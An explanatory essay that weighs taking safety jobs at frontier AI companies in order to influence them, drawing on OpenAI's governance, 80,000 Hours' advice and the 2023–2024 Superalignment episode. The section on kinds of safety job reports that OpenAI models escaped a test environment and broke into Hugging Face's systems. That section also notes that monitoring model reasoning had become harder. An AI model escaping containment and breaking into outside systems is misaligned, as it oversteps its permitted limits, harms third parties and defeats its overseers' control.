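# Taking safety jobs at frontier AI companies in order to influence them: the argument and its record

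## Safety jobs at AI companies and the decisions they might affect

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all employ safety staff to reduce serious harm from AI. Some of these staff believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they joined partly because they expected to be able to change what the company does from the inside. People who worry about AI have heard versions of the advice to take safety jobs for this reason since the early 2020s. Whether it is good advice depends on what safety staff do, which company decisions their work affects, and who makes those decisions.

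"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of harms. For regulatory purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its risk categories include large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Many people who take safety jobs have larger catastrophes in mind, up to human extinction.

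In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, largely rewritten in August 2024), the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours accepts that most jobs at these companies speed up AI progress and so leave everyone less time to prepare. It calls this argument "very powerful" but still recommends some of the jobs, because a lot of the important safety work happens inside the companies, where researchers have stronger models, more computing power and better information than they would elsewhere.

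### Kinds of safety job

Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend, and to notice when they don't. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, describes such work. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, and investigated why this had become harder with one family of OpenAI's models. Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. Both helped investigate a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

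A job like this carries no formal authority over what the company releases and no formal advisory role. Under OpenAI's published rules, an alignment researcher has the same right as any other employee to report a suspected breach of the safety framework and to ask for a summary of a model's test results. People in these jobs can have much more influence informally. Korbak co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy, and Balesni discussed commitments between companies with board members and senior executives.

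Dangerous-capability evaluators measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or find unknown flaws in well-defended software. Their job is advisory by design, since the company commissions the tests to inform a decision. At OpenAI this work belonged to a team called Preparedness. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold the work, divided by subject. Someone hired as an evaluator might therefore find a year later that test results feed into decisions quite differently.

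Security staff protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The controls include encryption, detailed logs, and rules requiring several people to approve access. Of the four kinds of job, this one probably involves the most day-to-day authority, because enforcing the rules is the job. But that authority covers who may access a model, not whether to build or release it. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is overall, and it says that of few other roles.

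Internal policy staff write and run the company's own safety rules. Jasmine Wang, the letter's third author, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how much risk a system poses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce safety documentation of this general kind before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Policy staff advise executives, but once executives adopt a rule, the drafter's wording applies to every later model until someone changes it.

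### The decisions at stake

Outsiders most notice a company's decisions about whether to train or release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A month earlier, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

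Computing power is a less visible matter, but safety researchers need it for experiments and compete for it with product teams. OpenAI once publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a single safety team, which reportedly never got it. Safety measures can also require computing power that doesn't go to a safety team. In August 2026, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. According to Constantin, this adds roughly 20% to the computation, and someone had to agree to pay for it.

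Companies also decide what to promise in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and lawmakers have begun to include these documents in reporting requirements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the company can put protections in place.

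The details of a framework can matter as much as its existence. When OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk there and moved it to other company policies. It also said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change, and still keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Safety staff could in principle have made these conditions stricter or looser.

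Finally, companies take positions on laws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to make frontier developers secure their systems, and to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release. 80,000 Hours credits governance staff at AI companies with contributing to a US executive order on AI. It adds that such staff have an obvious conflict of interest, since they help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

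### Who formally decides

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's procedure in some detail. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has reached either of two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold opens up a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. If the model has reached a threshold, the committee reads a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections.

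The committee makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That same person is responsible for resourcing the safety work. Company leaders appoint the committee's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leaders can also make decisions without the committee, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.

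OpenAI's board oversees the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon had to take him back, and it has been unclear since then how much power the board has in practice.

The process for changing the rules is somewhat different. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists who may propose amendments to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of two safety teams, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go before the board's safety committee. Ordinary researchers are not on the list, so they would have to persuade someone who is.

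These arrangements were in force in May 2026, when the newer document referred readers to the older one's appendix for decisions about release. They may be changing. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework to classify a model called Astra as the company's first at the Critical threshold. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model also had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. Extra reviews give safety staff more chances to object, but not necessarily more power to affect the decision.

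Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 left the decision to release a highly capable model with the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company, of their decision. The officer's post was therefore a safety job with a formal say over releases, but co-founders have filled it, and a new recruit should not expect to. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval to internal governance bodies rather than a named executive. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the position in late 2026 may differ.

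### 80,000 Hours

Much of the public argument about these jobs has involved 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that currently focuses on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. It publishes research and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free one-to-one advice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Work with us*, more than 3,000 people have told the charity that they significantly changed their career plans because of it.

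The largest donor to 80,000 Hours by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. By January 2026 the charity had received about £45 million in total, and 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts Coefficient Giving's share at over £20 million. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are relevant to a reader weighing the charity's advice, though they don't show that the advice is wrong.

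The 80,000 Hours job board is a curated list of vacancies at other organisations. 80,000 Hours explains in its FAQ that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, and that it may list a job for the good the job does directly or for what the holder will learn. Staff usually spend less than a minute on each vacancy when they already know the employer and the type of role. In 2024, people publicly disputed whether the board should list OpenAI's vacancies at all. In July 2026, the board's manager announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, arguing that AI had become "an all-hands-on-deck situation".

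### Three reasons to take the job

People who recommend safety jobs at frontier AI companies tend to give three reasons without clearly separating them. The first is direct work, meaning the research, evaluation or security work that the employee does. The second is career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that make a person's later work more effective. The third is influence from inside, meaning changes to the company's decisions that happen because a particular employee, or group of employees, works there.

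Suppose a researcher at OpenAI builds a better tool for catching a misbehaving model. Building the tool is direct work, and the tool keeps its value if other companies adopt it, whatever OpenAI's executives think of the researcher. What the researcher learns is career capital, which they can later take to a government institute or a nonprofit. The researcher influences OpenAI from inside only if the company then monitors a training run it would otherwise have left unmonitored, and does so because the researcher or their team pressed for it.

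That last condition is hard to check because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and companies change course for many reasons. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring became compulsory afterwards. Safety staff may well have argued for the change, but the break-in alone might have prompted it.

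The reasons also fail in different ways. Direct work can be useful even at a company that ignores its safety staff, and 80,000 Hours says people can reduce risk in some roles even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. Building career capital has other drawbacks. High pay makes it hard to leave, colleagues can gradually change a person's views for bad reasons, and some later employers distrust anyone who still owns shares in an AI company. Influence from inside is useful only if it changes the decisions of someone with the power to make them.

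80,000 Hours has been cautious about taking a job in order to influence a company from inside. In its article on frontier companies, it writes that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it could be a bonus. Its emphasis is slightly different on its job board, where it lists the chance to improve an organisation, or make it less harmful, among the reasons a job at a harmful organisation can be worth taking.

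## The argument for influence from inside, as it stood by early 2024

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, a review of these jobs that it would largely rewrite in August 2024. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". The review listed three advantages: many of the roles might reduce risk, they build career capital, and they offer a chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards. The disadvantages were fierce competition for places, the stress of continually checking whether one's job does harm, and the risk of helping to build dangerous systems.

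The charity also defended some jobs outside safety. In February 2024 the review's author replied publicly to a critic who objected to listing these jobs on its job board. He wrote that working at a frontier company could be the best career step for some readers, even in a non-safety role. He did not say how much of the benefit would come from influence. In the review, 80,000 Hours thought career capital was probably the biggest effect of the job for people early in their careers, who would have little impact of any kind at first.

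### The premises

80,000 Hours did not write out the case for influence as a formal argument, but the case needs roughly five premises.

The argument starts from the claim that these companies' conduct matters enormously. 80,000 Hours thought that a leading and careful company could help prevent a catastrophe by using early, safe systems for safety research, designing tests for danger and warning others about the results, setting an example on security, and lobbying governments for useful rules. A careless or unlucky company could speed up the race, draw in less cautious competitors, or build the system that causes the catastrophe. If so, even a small shift in one company's conduct could matter a lot.

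The argument also assumes that the companies' choices are not already settled. An employee has nothing to change if the leaders would have been careful anyway, or if competition leaves them no room for caution. 80,000 Hours said the companies faced constant trade-offs between success and caution. In 2023 it thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but it was not sure that any of them was managing to balance the two. When a reader asked which company to choose, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view.

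The argument also requires that employees be able to affect those choices. The review is more cautious about this than its list of advantages suggests. It says readers "probably won't be able to influence many specific decisions" unless they are, or could become, very senior. For everyone else, it suggests a gradual effect on the company's culture.

The last two premises are that a recruit would do better than whoever would otherwise have had the job, and that the good they do would outweigh any harm from helping the company build more capable models. The 2023 review discusses that harm at length but does not discuss who else might fill the job.

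### Five channels of influence

A safety researcher can influence a company by producing research that it adopts, such as a better test that becomes part of its release process. But someone still has to act on the results. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. One interviewee's team had got a fairness measure built into the system their company used to compare versions of its products. The interviewee said that getting it included was one thing and "having people take action on it is another".

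Staff can also draft internal rules. 80,000 Hours thought companies often had too few people to develop and carry out good policies, such as those for testing their own models. Whoever fills that gap writes the first draft, and busy executives may keep most of it. Rules can take a while to gain force. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described a product review that was optional at first, so ethics staff had to chase teams to take part, but later became compulsory with support from the company's leaders.

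Some jobs carry the right to approve or veto a decision, which is the most direct channel of influence, but these jobs seem to be rare. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, ran a workshop for people interested in responsible AI, in which several groups asked for a veto that no other consideration could override. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, but a member can still put an objection on record, and an executive may hesitate to overrule advice that the board might later read.

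Almost anyone at a company can try to persuade colleagues. 80,000 Hours suggested that a good employee could become part of the organisation's "conscience". It advised people to spend nearly all their time doing their own job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. It also warned that a clumsy advocate can make the case for caution look weak. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an ethics worker who rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. This approach probably works well when a safer product is also a better one, but it is less useful to someone who wants the company to delay or drop the product.

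Finally, an employee can threaten to leave. 80,000 Hours mentioned internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation as options for someone who sees the company doing something really harmful. A resignation can draw attention from colleagues and the press, but threatening to resign matters more for changing a decision from inside.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) described two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to put things right, which he called voice. Hirschman (2008) pointed out in *Exit and voice* that the two are not mutually exclusive.

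The idea grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which the journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) recounts. The trains were poor, yet nobody pressed for reform, because the most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private lorries and no longer complained to the railways. Hirschman concluded that voice is much weaker when an organisation loses its most valuable members or the customers who care most about quality. But voice also depends on exit being possible. Lowenstein gives the example of business partners, who settle their differences by talking but know that either could walk away.

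By the same logic, a safety researcher who wants an executive to delay a release has a stronger voice if they could credibly leave. The executive loses little by ignoring a researcher who can't afford to resign. If the researcher could easily move to another employer, ignoring the request might mean losing months of work, and perhaps some of the researcher's colleagues too.

A threat to resign works only if the executive believes that the researcher will leave if the company refuses and stay if it agrees. A researcher who is expected to leave regardless, or stay regardless, has no leverage. Hirschman remarked on how reluctant American public officials are to resign in protest over policy. If safety staff are equally reluctant, and their employers know it, the threat will have little effect.

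80,000 Hours recommended having at least 6 to 12 months of savings and avoiding any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to switch jobs. It was mainly worried that people would stay too long in a harmful job, but the same savings also make a threat to resign more believable.

*Exit vs. Voice*, a 2020 economics working paper about investors and customers, finds that in a competitive world, engaging with companies does more to make them behave responsibly than divestment and boycotts do. This gives some support to employees who stay and argue, but the comparison is loose, since shareholders can vote and employees usually can't.

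Around the end of 2020 and in 2021, a large group of staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, vice-president of research; Daniela Amodei, vice-president of safety and policy; Chris Olah, who led the team that studied the inner workings of models; and Jack Clark, the policy director. These were about the most influential posts that someone worried about AI could hope to reach, yet all four chose to leave rather than stay and press for change. Their reasons may have differed, so the departures don't show that each of them had tried and failed to change the company.

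The effect on those who stayed is hard to judge. OpenAI lost several senior people who cared about catastrophic risk, the kind of loss Hirschman worried about. But none of the seven people on its main alignment team went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI some time later. The company also hired others, including Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. Anthropic's founders started a competitor, which added to the race but gave safety staff at OpenAI somewhere else to go. That probably made later threats to leave more credible.

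### A formula for the expected influence

The premises can be turned into a rough estimate of what a recruit's influence is worth:

**Net value = D × H × C × V − A**

- *D* is the chance that an important decision arises while the person works there, and is still open when it does.
- *H* is the chance that the person is heard, if such a decision arises. They have to learn of it in time, and their view has to reach someone with the power to decide.
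- *C* is the person's effect on the outcome once they are heard. It is the chance that the company makes the better decision with this person in the job, minus the chance that it does so with whoever it would otherwise have hired.
- *V* is the value of the better decision compared with the worse one, for example the amount by which it lowers the risk of a catastrophe.
- *A* is the harm the person does by speeding up capabilities, again compared with whoever would otherwise have been hired.

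If several decisions might come up, the first four factors should be multiplied for each decision and the results added. The value of direct work and career capital is separate, so a job can be worth taking even if this sum is close to zero.

The formula assumes that the recruit and the alternative hire are equally likely to be heard. If they aren't, *H* and *C* can't be separated. Suppose the company would make the better decision with probability *b* if it heard from neither. The recruit is heard with probability *H₁* and, when heard, raises the chance of the better decision to *q₁*. For the alternative hire, these probabilities are *H₂* and *q₂*. Then *H × C* becomes *H₁(q₁ − b) − H₂(q₂ − b)*. A recruit with excellent judgement can therefore do less good than an ordinary candidate whom executives listen to more often.

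Because the factors multiply, one small factor makes the product small. Even three 50% chances, for example, multiply to one in eight. *C* can also be negative, as it would be for the clumsy advocate 80,000 Hours warns about.

The factors also tend to be negatively correlated. Decisions about whether to train or release a model probably have the highest *V*, but they involve few people, so *H* is low for most staff. Someone who combines *V* from a release decision with *H* from a conversation with their manager about which experiment to run will get an estimate that is much too high.

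People who find the argument attractive often start from *V*. If a decision might help avert human extinction, even a tiny chance of changing it seems worth a career. But *A* has equally large stakes, since speeding up dangerous systems could contribute to the same catastrophe. Large stakes are a reason to take both sides of the subtraction seriously, but they don't show which is bigger.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

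According to the replaceability argument, taking a job at a company with many good applicants changes little, because someone else would have filled it. If the next person on the list is about as able and as worried about AI as the person hired, *C* is close to zero, however often the person hired speaks up.

People sometimes use the same argument to defend taking these jobs, saying that a recruit isn't speeding anything up if someone else would have done the work. That is a fair point about *A*, but *C* uses the same comparison. A recruit who assumes they are replaceable when working out the harm has to assume the same when working out the good, unless there is some reason why the two should differ.

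The case for influence from inside is strongest when the next candidate is just as good an engineer but cares much less about catastrophic risk. The company then advances at the same speed whoever it hires, so *A* is near zero, while *C* could be well above zero. Safety teams mostly attract applicants who are already worried, so the next candidate there may well hold similar views. The difference in outlook is probably larger in product or general engineering jobs, but nobody in those jobs has a mandate to raise safety concerns, so *H* is likely to be lower.

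Defenders can also reply that the number of jobs isn't fixed. 80,000 Hours believed that companies were short of people to work on internal policy, and another strong applicant might lead a company to hire two people instead of one. An unsuccessful candidate might also do useful safety work elsewhere, though they might instead take a job building more powerful models.

80,000 Hours also described these jobs as extremely competitive to enter. This is consistent with what it said about shortages, because a company can reject hundreds of people and still struggle to find one with a rare skill. The two claims together suggest that replaceability varies a lot between posts. Outsiders can't see who came second for a job, and even successful candidates seldom find out, so any figure for *C* is largely a guess.

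### The acceleration objection

Critics of these careers object that the work speeds up AI progress and leaves less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours largely agreed. Its best guess in 2023 was that broadly advancing AI capabilities is "probably harmful", but it gave four reasons why some capabilities work might not be.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, and people have a poor record of predicting which work will help safety. This only partly helps the defenders, because it means some jobs with "safety" in the title will also speed up capabilities, for instance by making a model reliable enough to sell.

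Faster progress by cautious companies might also keep less cautious ones out of the field. A critic replied that staff at each of the three leading companies could make this argument about the other two while competing with them, and asked whether OpenAI's quick release of ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. The argument depends on one company being clearly more careful than the rest, and 80,000 Hours wasn't confident enough to name one.

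The charity's third reason was that much work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people could then use those models to reduce risk. Work on getting existing language models to follow instructions might be an example. The critic asked what evidence there was for this.

The remaining reason is the risk of a hardware overhang. If AI progress slows while computing power keeps growing, developers might later use the accumulated power to make a sudden jump. Safety researchers would then have less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study. The critic answered that computing power doesn't grow independently of the AI companies, because their orders lead chipmakers to produce more. If so, slowing down would also slow hardware growth, at least partly.

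80,000 Hours weighed these reasons and still thought the loss of time mattered more. It asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to roles that advance capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. The respondents disagreed. 80,000 Hours itself told readers to avoid work on making large training runs more efficient unless they felt very good about the company, and it suspected marketing and fundraising jobs added to hype. It thought many junior capabilities roles would do no harm and some might do good.

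The charity was also unsure whether it can be morally permissible to take a job that causes serious harm, even if the overall effect is good. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend such roles, but said it could easily change its mind. The formula can't settle this question because it lets a larger benefit make up for any amount of harm, which many people's ethics don't allow.

The objection is strongest against the non-safety roles that 80,000 Hours' staff defended in February 2024, because people in those roles are the most likely to speed up capabilities and the least likely to have a formal say over safety. A defender could still argue that one junior engineer adds very little speed and learns a great deal, but that is an argument about career capital rather than influence.

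### What earlier ethics staff reported

By early 2024 researchers had hardly studied safety staff at frontier AI companies. But they had interviewed staff in the related field of AI ethics, or responsible AI, which is largely about making products fair, private and transparent. These staff had been trying to change technology companies from inside for several years.

In late 2019 Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. They found some participants through referrals from earlier ones. More than half worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official job. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, including, for comparison, four machine-learning workers without an ethics focus. Many of those they approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also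 spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. Both samples are small, and the people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk.

Several people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that coworkers had listened to their concerns because of their seniority. Most described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if a news organisation such as ProPublica found out about a problem. That tactic relies on an outsider being able to discover and understand the problem.

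Frequent reorganisations also made it hard for staff to be heard, because those who depended on personal relationships had to rebuild them each time. One intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Changing the outcome was harder still. Product managers controlled the time and money, and launch dates took priority. Most colleagues were friendly, and one interviewee remembered pressure to get the product out but no hostility. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or monthly users. The intern's team had to show that leaving a problem alone would cost the company more than fixing it, and he never saw anyone produce strong enough evidence.

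Trying to exert influence from inside was hard on some people. One interviewee started his company's AI ethics work and then left, because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw nothing in place to protect him. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit because voice had become too risky.

Interviews from 2023 suggest that the work had become better organised, but that the staff doing it had not gained matching authority. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to 26 people at eight companies between February and July. These staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them, since measurement rarely interferes with a launch. One, at a company with well-developed ethics guidelines and release procedures, was told before a major release that the team had three months and that its findings would make no difference. Several interviewees seemed content with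 an advisory role, and one thought product managers should make the final decision.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found more specialised roles and more routine procedures than in the early years. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The figure counts studies, so it doesn't show how many companies do this. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies are much better evidence about whether staff feel heard than about *C*, which depends on what a company would have decided without those staff.

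It isn't clear how far these findings apply to safety staff at frontier companies. A leading alignment researcher has rare skills and other offers, so a threat to resign should count for more than it would from a volunteer on a fairness project. Some frontier companies also have founders who say they worry about catastrophic risk, which may make them more willing to listen. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that product leaders tended to dismiss harms that seemed hypothetical, and in early 2024 the catastrophes that worried safety staff had not happened. The ethics staff in their study made the most progress when they could cite existing or expected regulation, and safety staff had less to cite because few laws then dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

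## OpenAI from November 2023 to late 2024: what safety staff could and could not change

In 2023, some people at OpenAI who worried about catastrophic risk had a great deal of formal power, unlike most of the AI ethics staff whom researchers had interviewed. They held seats on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive, and led a research team to which OpenAI had publicly promised computing power. By the end of May 2024, those directors had left the board and the team no longer existed.

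### The board crisis

According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, OpenAI's charter allowed directors to halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. On 17 November 2023 they used a more ordinary power and dismissed Sam Altman. Their explanation, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and it did not mention safety. Lawfare describes the complaint as partly about safety, because the directors did not trust Altman to share safety-relevant information.

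Employees responded with a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other directors who had removed him left the board.

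The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not have run the company if 97% of the staff had left. One signatory, Noam Brown, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". The threat was also easy to believe, because nobody would have had to look for work. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reports that, according to the letter, Microsoft had offered every employee a job in a new unit under Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Everyone could also see whether the board had given in.

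Staff did not use this power for safety. According to Mobile World Live, they demanded that Altman and Brockman return, that the board resign, and that Bret Taylor and Will Hurd be appointed as independent directors. As a result, OpenAI lost several of the people who had both a strong concern about catastrophic risk and a formal vote.

Safety staff could hardly have done the same on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, later estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on long-term safety, roughly 4% of the 770 employees. Their skills were rare, but the company could have kept building products without them. Only 23 employees did not sign the letter, so some safety staff presumably did. They may still have worried about safety but thought that moving the whole company into Microsoft would be worse than having Altman back.

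### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The computing budget was therefore central to the plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It also invited machine-learning experts to apply, including those who had never worked on alignment.

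OpenAI's promise of computing power was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. OpenAI dedicated this computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected other teams to contribute alongside the new one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how the 20% was to be calculated. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year.

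But Kahn's six sources all said that the team never got anything close to 20%. The company reassessed the team's regular budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between these reviews, but executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of capacity blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

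Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. If they are right, the team's requests reached senior executives, who refused them. That would make *C*, the effect on the outcome once someone is heard, the weak factor in the formula for expected influence, rather than *H*, the chance of being heard.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and without him the team had nobody with enough political capital to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, and both are discouraging for a new recruit. The first suggests that the team's influence depended heavily on one co-founder, and the second that even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the company to deliver what it had promised.

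### What Sutskever and Leike said on leaving

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Fortune (2024) took this to suggest that he was not leaving over safety concerns. He did not say in the statement that he lacked influence, although he had clearly lost most of what he once had.

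Leike resigned the same week, at first without explanation. On Friday 17 May he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months, sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder to do.

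Of the 2024 leavers, Leike, an executive, gave the clearest report of lacking influence. But he did not mention the 20% promise or say that staff were powerless. He told his former colleagues that he believed they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed. Later reporting gave some support to his complaint about products. Sources told *Fortune* that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

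Altman and Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. Kahn describes this as partly a disagreement about method. Someone who shared their view could think it reasonable to give less computing power to a team working on hypothetical systems, though that would not explain why OpenAI had promised the team so much.

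By the time they replied, OpenAI had already disbanded the team and was reassigning its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said it was moving them into its wider research arm rather than keeping them in a separate team. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this explanation but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Kokotajlo later said that some of the researchers could continue similar projects in their new teams. Some of the direct work may therefore have continued, though without a team whose leaders could argue for it.

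Commenters on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post from that week, disagreed about whether the Superalignment team had ever had any influence. One called the team safetywashing, arguing that OpenAI would only do alignment work that didn't slow it down, and welcomed the resignations because they made the staff's lack of power public. Another replied that OpenAI contained factions, and that the team probably existed because the faction worried about safety had pushed for it. This commenter argued that if OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying, not on technical research that few policymakers had heard of. The second account seems more plausible, since Sutskever co-led the team and had made alignment his main research focus. It implies that safety staff did influence OpenAI in 2023, but could not protect what they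 had won once they lost the struggle over the board.

### The exit agreements

People who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to describe any of this. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign. According to her summary, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it banned them from ever criticising OpenAI and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

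Kokotajlo refused to sign when he quit in April. He gave up equity that was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI*. Few people could afford to do that, and those with more equity stood to lose more by speaking.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he hadn't known about the clause and called it one of the few things that had embarrassed him as chief executive. He added that the company had been correcting its standard exit papers for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

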